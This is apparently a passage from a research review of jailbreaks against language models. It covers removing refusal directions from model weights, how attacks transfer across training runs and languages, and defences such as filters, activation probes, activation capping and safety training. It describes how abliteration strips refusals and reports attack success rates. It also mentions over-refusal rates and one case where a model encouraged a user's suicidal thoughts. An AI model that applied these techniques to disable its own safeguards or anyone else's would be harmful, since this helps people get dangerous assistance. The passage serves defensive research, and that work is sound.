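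Finding the single best attack is much less reliable. The prompts included 91 jailbreak templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The template with the highest success rate kept first place in 67% of model pairs when only the post-training seed changed (95% interval 55% to 79%), but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed (19% to 35%). Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes are due to sampling, including some of those between post-training seeds. But even when one template led another by more than 20 points, a second pretraining run reversed the order 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a second post-training run.

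The correlation of 0.811 arises partly because almost any model tends to refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest templates. Chang and colleagues estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, then removed both from the scores. On the prompts where they could do this, the gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the difference between runs is therefore in which templates work with which requests.

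These differences can identify a model's pretraining run. The pattern of successes on 50 randomly chosen prompts matched a model to its own run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time. This has not been tested after fine-tuning on different data.

All these results concern refusals, and nobody measured whether the responses gave useful harmful help. The judge, WildGuard, also failed to detect many refusals. It estimated average vulnerability at 52.8%, which a human audit reduced to 27.8%. Such errors could inflate the agreement between models that write nearly identical responses, so two members of the team labelled 1,200 responses from four models to check. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 higher with WildGuard's labels. The gap remains with human labels, but the interval is wide.

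### What one checkpoint says about its recipe

Training data affects how often jailbreaks succeed more than it affects which ones succeed. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Even so, comparing two recipes using one model from each is unreliable. In 23.4% of comparisons, the single models ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model's average vulnerability had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate for its recipe, nearly as large as the standard deviation between recipes, 3.5 points. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points. A difference of a few points between two model families, each represented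 by one checkpoint, could therefore easily come from chance in training.

### A refusal direction from another run

Chang and colleagues also tested whether separate pretraining runs refuse by the same internal mechanism. They used twelve models from three pretraining runs of one recipe, each post-trained with four different seeds. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%. Removing a random direction changed that share by at most 2.5 percentage points in the three models tested. For five of the twelve models, no candidate direction passed all the usual checks, so the team dropped the check that limits side effects on harmless answers.

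A direction taken from one model had almost no effect on a model from a different pretraining run when applied unchanged. This is expected, because each run develops its own internal coordinates, and the third entry of the residual stream in one model needn't correspond to the third entry in another. Directions from different runs were almost perpendicular. But when two models shared a pretraining run, a direction from one worked on the other without adjustment in all twelve cases.

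The team then looked for a rotation that would line up the two models' activations on the same instructions. A rotation turns every vector together and preserves lengths and angles, so it can't create a refusal direction that wasn't in the original model. They scored each rotated direction by its effect relative to the target model's own:

T = (rate with rotated direction − original rate) / (rate with own direction − original rate)

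A score of 1 means that the direction taken from another model removed as much refusal as the model's own direction. The average was 0.90, and 11 of the 12 models met a criterion set in advance, while the other scored 0.43. When the team fitted the rotation to mismatched instructions as a control, the average was 0.04.

So the general mechanism seems to recur across runs, even though the numbers that describe it don't. But the rotated direction may not be the target's own. About half of the activations used to find the rotation came from chat-template tokens that every prompt contains. Without them, the rotated direction lined up poorly with the target's own for models from one of the three runs. The method also offers an attacker little, since anyone with the target's weights can calculate the target's own direction.

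The refusal direction also partly explains why different prompts succeed on different runs. For each prompt, the team changed how far one model's activations extended along its refusal direction to match the relative value in a model from another run. This moved the first model's pattern of refusals about 49% of the way towards the other model's, where 100% is the level of agreement between models from the same run. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the match worse. The rest of the difference must come from something other than the refusal direction, or from points in the model that this edit did not reach.

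### What the small models leave open

Chang and colleagues' largest models have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people usually attack. Repeating the pretraining of larger models takes a lot of compute. One 1B rerun took about 745 GPU-hours on H200s, and they cite a project in which each of ten 7B runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s.

For the recipe the team tested at several sizes, the gap in correlation was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap may shrink further in larger models, but three sizes of one recipe aren't enough to establish a trend. If it does, testing one large checkpoint would be a better guide to other runs than these results suggest.

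Large commercial models also get much more post-training. Chang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and preference training but left out the reinforcement learning that some developers add. It is unknown whether intensive safety training would make separate runs more alike. Replacing the safety examples with another public set produced nearly the same gap (0.178 compared with 0.175), so the result doesn't depend on one set of refusals.

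Agreement within a run was high among models that differed only in the order of their post-training examples. But people who adapt an open-weight model usually train it on new data, so a prompt that works on the original may carry over less well to their version.

### Do newer releases resist the edit?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, claims that newer models are harder to edit by removing directions. He wrote that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration", but that on the latest generation "traditional directional ablation tends to be woefully inadequate". He made the claim while presenting his own alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA). ARA searches for weight changes rather than a refusal direction, and aims to make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones without altering how it processes harmless ones.

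Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, released 9 to 23 months apart. He edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA, using the same limits on the search and on how much an edit could change the model. He then measured how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Apart from a few overlaps, the search had not used these prompts. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

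| Older and newer release | Before editing | Direction-based, average | Direction-based, range of methods | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | −4.7 to +26.9 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −4.7 to +16.4 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +14.4 to +61.4 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −4.3 to +3.5 | −0.7 |
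| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +4.2 to +34.1 | +14.2 |

Direction-based editing left the newer releases with anywhere from about 1 point less refusal to 37 points more than their predecessors. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often. Direction-based methods left far more refusal in the newer one, but ARA did not. The Mistral pair doesn't fit, because the direction-based methods removed refusal from both models about equally well.

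The first column matters because a newer model may refuse more even before editing. In the two Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more after direction-based editing, but by about the same margin as before. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 17.9 points more before editing but no more than the older one afterward. Adjusted for these initial differences, the comparisons suggest resistance to direction-based editing mainly in OLMo.

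### Why Gemma's result reversed

Young took 772 of his harmful prompts from four public benchmarks and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that he had compiled himself. After direction-based editing, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the public requests. The average depends on the mixture:

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7

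Young's public prompts made the newer Gemma look slightly easier to edit than its predecessor, but the code prompts made it look strongly resistant. Part of this difference existed before the edits, when the newer Gemma refused code requests 27.0 points more often than its predecessor and public ones 5.7 points less often. Google may have strengthened refusals of malicious coding in particular, though the test can't show why the change occurred. OLMo's increase appeared on both sets of prompts but was much larger on the public ones (45.2 points, compared with 4.8 on the code prompts).

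The choice of editing method had a similarly large effect on Gemma. The simplest direction-based method failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. ARA reduced the same model's refusal rate to 0.6%, so an auditor who tried only the simplest method would have called the model highly resistant. Leaving out the failed edit changes the pair's direction-based average from +4.7 to −1.1 points.

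### Why single runs limit the verdicts

Each editing search involves random choices, and Young ran only one search per method on each of the eight larger models. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points, and the apparent effect of the newer release under ARA fell from +14.2 points to 0.0.

From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one edited model. The difference between two independently edited models is noisier:

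9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points

He therefore treated a difference between two releases as distinguishable from search noise only if it exceeded about 26 points, twice that value. Five of the 16 comparisons between larger models, each using one method, exceeded this threshold. The OLMo result is more convincing partly because it averages over several methods, which reduces the noise. Its average is +36.9 points, with a 95% interval from 22.1 to 51.7.

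The noise estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and may not apply to the larger ones, which have 22 to 32 billion. Young also tried assuming the noise is smaller when a refusal rate is near 0% or 100%. Of the changes between releases before adjusting for the originals, only the direction-based increase in OLMo still stood out under that assumption. Young could not tell from the repeats which assumption was better. The opposite ARA results for Qwen and Gemma each depend on one edited copy per model.

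Some apparent resistance also comes from architecture, because rescaling in some models, including Gemma and OLMo, restores part of a removed direction. Correcting one of the methods for this lowered refusal by 19.9 points in Gemma-4-31B but by only 4.2 points in its predecessor. The correction also cut Gemma-4-31B's average benchmark score by 21.4 points. Most of the OLMo difference for that method remained after the correction.

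A model that kept much of its refusal in Young's experiment may still lose most of it to an edit made with more effort or looser limits. A publicly available abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of Young's harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% after the best of his own edits. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The public copies changed the models' answers to harmless prompts more than Young's edits did, but their average capability scores stayed within a point of the originals'. Young's rates therefore show how much refusal remained under his limits, and they don't predict how much would remain after a determined attack.

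### From one language to another

Removing a refusal direction calculated from English prompts also reduces refusals in many other languages. Transfer between languages is easier than transfer between pretraining runs because the model's weights and internal coordinates stay the same. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They removed the English direction from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families and tested them on 572 harmful prompts per language. Refusals fell sharply in every language where they had been robust before. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with non-refusal rates near or above 90%.

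The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. However, the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, and in some languages it took little or no attack to get past their refusals. With its weights unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. The rates for Gemma-2-9B were 56.6% in Yoruba and 0.4% in English.

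Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text and software available for training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but only on Qwen2.5-14B. Without an edit, the model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction raised the Belarusian rate to 99%.

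The high starting rates in Bashkir and Tajik leave little room for an attack to show an effect. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each edit used:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 88% to 94% gives a score of 0.50, because it removes half of the remaining refusals. By this measure, the English direction had a substantial effect in all the languages tested. The Belarusian direction did too, except in Bashkir, where the score was only 0.13. Directions calculated in Bashkir and Tajik had little or no effect in either language. The Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir prompts, with a score of −1.30.

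Ivanova concludes that languages in which a model rarely refuses don't yield a usable direction. A likely reason is that the model's activations barely separate harmful from harmless prompts in those languages, so the difference between the average activations contains little information about refusal. But the conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised the Belarusian non-refusal rate from about 25% to 72%, a score of about 0.63 on Ivanova's scale.

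Adding the English direction to strengthen refusals also worked less well in these languages. It cut the non-refusal rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Speakers of these languages may therefore get weaker protection from both the original safety training and later attempts to reinforce it. However, both papers count any response that doesn't refuse as "compliance", and a model that is poor at Tajik may give an answer that neither refuses nor helps an attacker.

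## Which defences work, and against whom?

A company that hosts a model can screen prompts and responses or adjust the model's activations while it runs, and these measures stop many known attacks. They don't constrain someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person chooses what software to run the model with. That person faces only the defences that the developer trained into the weights, and edits to the weights have defeated several of those.

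| Defence | Who can impose it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and responses | The host | Anyone who runs their own copy |
| Monitors that read activations | The host | Anyone who runs their own copy |
| Steering while the model runs | The host | Anyone who runs their own copy |
| Safety training | The developer, before release | Anyone with the weights, if they can edit or retrain them |

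### Filters around a hosted model

A filter is separate software that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, the response before it reaches the user, or both. Meta built Llama Guard for this purpose. A filter on responses can catch a harmful answer no matter how the attacker got past the model's refusal, but it can fail if the attacker also gets the model to disguise the answer.

Simpler filters do badly against personas. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compared several defences on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of the attention that transformers use. Bosco and Srinivasan sent 200 harmful requests under each of three attacks: role-play, a fictional frame, and prefix injection, which gets the model to start its response with words of agreement. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless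 prompts that sound harmful.

| Defence | Over-refusal | ASR: role-play | ASR: fictional frame | ASR: prefix injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 19.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 29.0% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 62.0% |
| Refusal steering, always on | 86.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Refusal steering, when a detector fires | 12.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% |

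A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the strings of odd characters in some automated attacks. Role-play prompts are fluent prose, so the filter stopped none of them, and it also blocked some harmless prompts. SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority result. It works best against attacks that depend on exact wording, and persona attacks don't depend on it.

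The last two rows use the same steering and differ only in when it applies, so the detector accounts for the low over-refusal. The detector can also work without steering. In a separate test, returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired cut ASR from 100% to 0%. Over-refusal stayed at 2.0% on safe XSTest prompts but rose from 32.5% to 47.5% on a harder set from OR-Bench. Detector-triggered steering gave almost the same results, with 46.3% over-refusal on the harder set.

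### Monitors that read the prompt's representation

The detector in that study is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A host can run one because it has access to the activations. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

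*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested probes against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's response and the model continues from them. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, refused 63% to 100% of plain harmful requests, but at most 5% when the response began with a short phrase of agreement. In the smallest Qwen model, 94% of the responses that didn't refuse contained coherent harmful content. Two larger models resisted a little better, with refusals falling from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

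The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all four small models. An attack on the response can't change this, because the probes use activations from before the response begins. Less predictably, the models represented harm strongly even in the requests they went on to answer, which had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A host that lets customers write the start of a response could use such a probe to block these attacks. On the attacked requests, Kwon's probe flagged every harmful prompt and no ordinary harmless one. It did worse on XSTest, where it flagged 12% of the safe prompts. Unsafe XSTest prompts scored only 0.49 on average, compared with 0.97 for the AdvBench requests used to train it. When trained on more varied harmful prompts, the probe caught more of the unsafe XSTest prompts but also flagged 64% of the safe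 ones. The AUC of 0.99 therefore applies to one style of request, and a detector for general use would have to work on a much wider range.

Personas are a harder test because they change the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found that activations over the request still distinguished harm inside role-play wrappers, which suggests that a monitor could work there. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the signal itself. Bosco and Srinivasan saw complete failures in both directions:

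- In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector fired on every plain harmful prompt but on none inside a DAN persona wrapper.
- In two transformers, a detector trained only on plain prompts fired on every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template.

Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed the second problem in the transformers, but not at one of the two places monitored in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a state-space design.

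An attacker can also write prompts specifically to evade the detector. In one test, this raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. In another, on Falcon-Mamba, the detector still flagged all 100 prompts.

### The Assistant Axis

Steering needs access to the running model but no retraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its default character, then limited movement along it. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

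The team listed 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. Each model they studied answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model rated how fully each response took on the role, and the team discarded responses that failed to do so. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining responses to get vectors for each role, and did the same for the model's default character.

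Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first such direction had consultants and reviewers towards one end and bards, ghosts or tricksters towards the other. The order of the roles was nearly the same in each model, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default character was within 3% of the full range from the consultants' end.

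Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference of averages:

a = mean(h as the default Assistant) − mean(h in full role-play)

This calculation is like the one that gives the refusal direction, but it compares characters instead of requests. At each model's middle layer, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component. They recommend using the difference of averages because the first component may not correspond to the Assistant in every model.

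The axis probably exists before post-training. Gemma's base model, which has had no post-training, gave almost the same principal components. Base models steered along the axis more often completed a sentence about their job with a supportive role, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training may therefore move a model towards helpful characters it learned from ordinary text, which would explain why a prompt can move it away again.

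### How persona jailbreaks move a model

To test the link with harm, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of persona prompts and harmful questions from Shah and colleagues. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful with the persona as the system prompt, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without it. The judge model's labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 responses.

Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful responses substantially, and steering away increased them slightly. In some models, refusals rose only a little. More often, the model stayed on the subject and gave a harmless answer. In one example, Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

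In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its activations started far from the Assistant end. They moved further away when the user asked about the character's background, but moved back when the user asked for practical explanations, and were in the normal range after several of them. Qwen had consistently helped with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

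In a larger test on Qwen, the team created 2,750 opening exchanges with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further an opening moved the model from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. The character also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

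A model can also drift without an attack. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept all three models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

### Capping the movement

Lu and colleagues call their defence activation capping. It leaves activations alone when they extend far enough along the axis and pushes them back up to a threshold when they don't:

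h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and *τ* is the threshold. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), *h* is (2, 1) and *τ* is 5, then *h·v* is 2. This is 3 below the threshold, so the formula adds 3*v* to *h* and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along the axis is exactly 5. If *h·v* had been 5 or more, the minimum would have been 0 and *h* would not have changed.

The team applied the cap to a block of middle-to-late layers in Qwen (8 of 64) and Llama (16 of 80). The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the values they recorded while mapping the roles. They say this is close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so the cap probably alters many of those too.

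With the best settings, harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings raised a few slightly. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still played the broker but suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

A 60% cut from starting rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave 26% to 35% of responses harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the cut may be smaller on new prompts. They tested existing jailbreaks, written without knowledge of the cap. Their four capability benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, and a cap could plausibly make a model worse at harmless fiction, since it limits departures from the default character.

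The cap also works only if the attack moves the model along this axis. It would probably do little against Zhong and Li's "compliant persona" vector, which is almost perpendicular to the axis, although an attacker who can add vectors can switch the cap off anyway.

### Strengthening refusal and removing the persona

Bosco and Srinivasan used the usual refusal direction and a second direction, the change that a role-play wrapper makes to the activations on a harmful prompt. They took both from a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. The table shows attack success rates for role-play on Falcon-Mamba and for a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, a transformer.

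| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, role-play | Mistral-7B, stronger persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Remove the persona component | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Removing the persona component barely helped by itself but helped a lot once refusal was stronger. Strengthening refusal in Falcon-Mamba raised the number of responses that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but some then returned to the persona and complied. These responses suggest that strengthening refusal affects how an answer starts, while the persona in the prompt continues to influence the rest, which would explain why removing the persona component helps at that point. Strengthening refusal further produced broken text.

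The 38.0% figure comes from steering at one layer. Strengthening refusal at several layers lowered role-play ASR to 30.0%, so the second direction improved on the best single-direction result by 12.5 points rather than 20.5.

The two-direction method doesn't work reliably in other settings. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the original role-play attack on Mistral only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The 5.0% in the table comes from a single run. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised role-play ASR from 63.5% to 78.0%. The two-direction method also failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, in a different way in each.

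Where the team measured the directions also mattered. In the residual stream of Mistral and Llama, the refusal and persona directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.76, so removing one also removed much of the other. At the attention output, where a layer writes new information, they were nearly perpendicular. The combined method left the attack success rate on Mistral at 100.0% when applied in the residual stream.

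Falcon-Mamba refused 12.0% of the harmless prompts with both directions in use, the same as its original rate, because the detector fired on none of them. This is a lenient test, since the team had trained the detector to let that kind of prompt through. Strengthening refusal without a detector blocked 86.0% of the harmless prompts.

A host with a working detector has little reason to steer the model. It can send a fixed refusal message instead, which gives the model no chance to return to the persona, so this would probably do better against role-play than the 17.5% that two-direction steering achieved. Bosco and Srinivasan present steering as a way to locate refusal and claim no advantage over the simple rule. Steering would be more useful if it could produce safe, helpful answers to harmful requests, as Lu and colleagues saw in some responses.

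### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

To constrain someone who holds the weights, a developer has to change the weights themselves before release. Several methods do this by exposing the model to an attack during training and rewarding the right response anyway:

minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of L(f(x) + δ, y)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *f(x)* is its activations on a prompt *x*, and *y* is the desired response. The loss *L* is large when the model is unlikely to give that response. The inner step finds the disturbance *δ* that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance.

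Searching for the worst *δ* takes a lot of computation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the search with directional ablation. They found that removing the refusal direction approximates the most damaging disturbance, and that text attacks work in a similar way. They therefore remove the direction while training the model to refuse, which takes much less computation than earlier adversarial training. They report that this made three models more resistant to a wide range of attacks.

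Young summarises results for this method and two others. On Llama-3-8B, this method reduced the success of refusal ablation from 53% to 10%. The second trains the model to give longer refusals that include an explanation, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. After this training, abliteration lowered refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. The third removes the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild refusal without it, and cut attack success by about 95%. Young's summary gives no over-refusal rates for any of the three, although a model trained to refuse under heavy disturbance might also refuse more harmless requests in normal use.

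These results mostly show resistance to the kind of edit the developers had in mind, but an attacker can use a different one. For example, ARA never calculates a refusal direction, so a defence that hides or duplicates that direction may not help against it. Young cites one such defence, which plants decoy directions to distort the calculation. It reduced the success of an automated edit from 88.7% to 18%.

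An attacker who tries many variations of an abliteration edit and keeps the best can defeat some defences based on fine-tuning. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B that Young cites, this attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against several such defences, compared with 99% against the undefended model. Young cites the result in connection with methods that disrupt harmful internal states or resist retraining, so it may not apply to the three above. Still, it shows that resisting one fixed edit is weak evidence that a defence will resist an attacker who tries many.

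Another defence that Young describes is to train the model so that, once an attacker removes refusal, most of its answers to hazardous requests are false. The attacker would get little usable help, but a judge that counts any attempt to answer as a successful attack would score the defence as a total failure. A legitimate user with an alarming question might also get a false answer, which could be worse than a refusal.

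### Training a character

Two projects train the model's character in the hope that safe behaviour follows. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses only 66 short statements and no harmful requests. It trains the model to agree with 45 statements about being conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and flattery. During this training, a search disturbs the model's activations, as in the formula above.

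The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and TAP uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, trait training | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B, trait training | 3% | 34% | 20% |

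The training worked well on Llama 3 and hardly at all on Llama 2. When the team reversed the target answers on Llama 3, ASR under TAP rose to 38%, so the content of the statements seems to matter. Traits that help in training may do harm as steering vectors. In steering experiments by Li and colleagues, a vector for the same traits, high conscientiousness and agreeableness, made Llama 3.1 comply with most harmful requests.

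Over-refusal is the biggest concern. After trait training, the model refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 99.6% for an older method that trains on harmful requests, but either model would be almost useless for such prompts. They give no figure for the original model, so it is unknown how the training changed this rate. Al Hasan and Biswas measured a refusal rate of about 11% for Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench, though perhaps on easier prompts.

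Le and colleagues also claim that performance fell by at most 0.9%. But in their results for Llama 3, the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.794 to 0.734, or about 8%. All the HarmBench attacks were prompts, so the results don't show whether the training still works after someone edits the weights.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, started much earlier, during pretraining. Using a constitution, a written list of values for the model to follow, they had a language model write short reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. These included every document that a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Each reflection commented on the document so far, in the first person, as the intended assistant. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training text.

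The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, adding the reflections throughout pretraining, only near the end, or both. They also trained models without reflections, and gave every model the same post-training. All the models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than those without, and adding them only near the end was enough to achieve this. Adding them from the start also made the model follow the constitution more closely and choose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas it had not trained on.

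The resistance didn't come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Across versions of the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter models, 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts were refused. SafeLM, an existing family of models pretrained for safety on ten times as much text, had a lower attack success rate but refused 33.2% of harmless prompts.

When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the resistance to jailbreaks disappeared. The models with reflections lost the most resistance, possibly because they represented harm more distinctly, which would make refusal easier to find and remove. Young cites a different study in which safety pretraining made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more robust to abliteration, so some forms of early training may help.

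The values from early training partly survived the edit. Models trained with reflections from the start still followed the constitution best and took the fewest risks in the dilemmas. But the team measured this by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to fixed answers. A model can favour the right option in a dilemma and still give detailed harmful instructions when asked. Similarly, some of Kabir and Tiganj's modified models could say that they should refuse a request and then carry it out.

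Ordinary retraining weakened refusal as well. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, ASR on direct JailbreakBench requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with or without early reflections. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept it at about 2%. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its customers can take this precaution with little extra training if it has suitable safety data, but the precaution doesn't stop someone who wants the model to comply, because they can leave those examples out.
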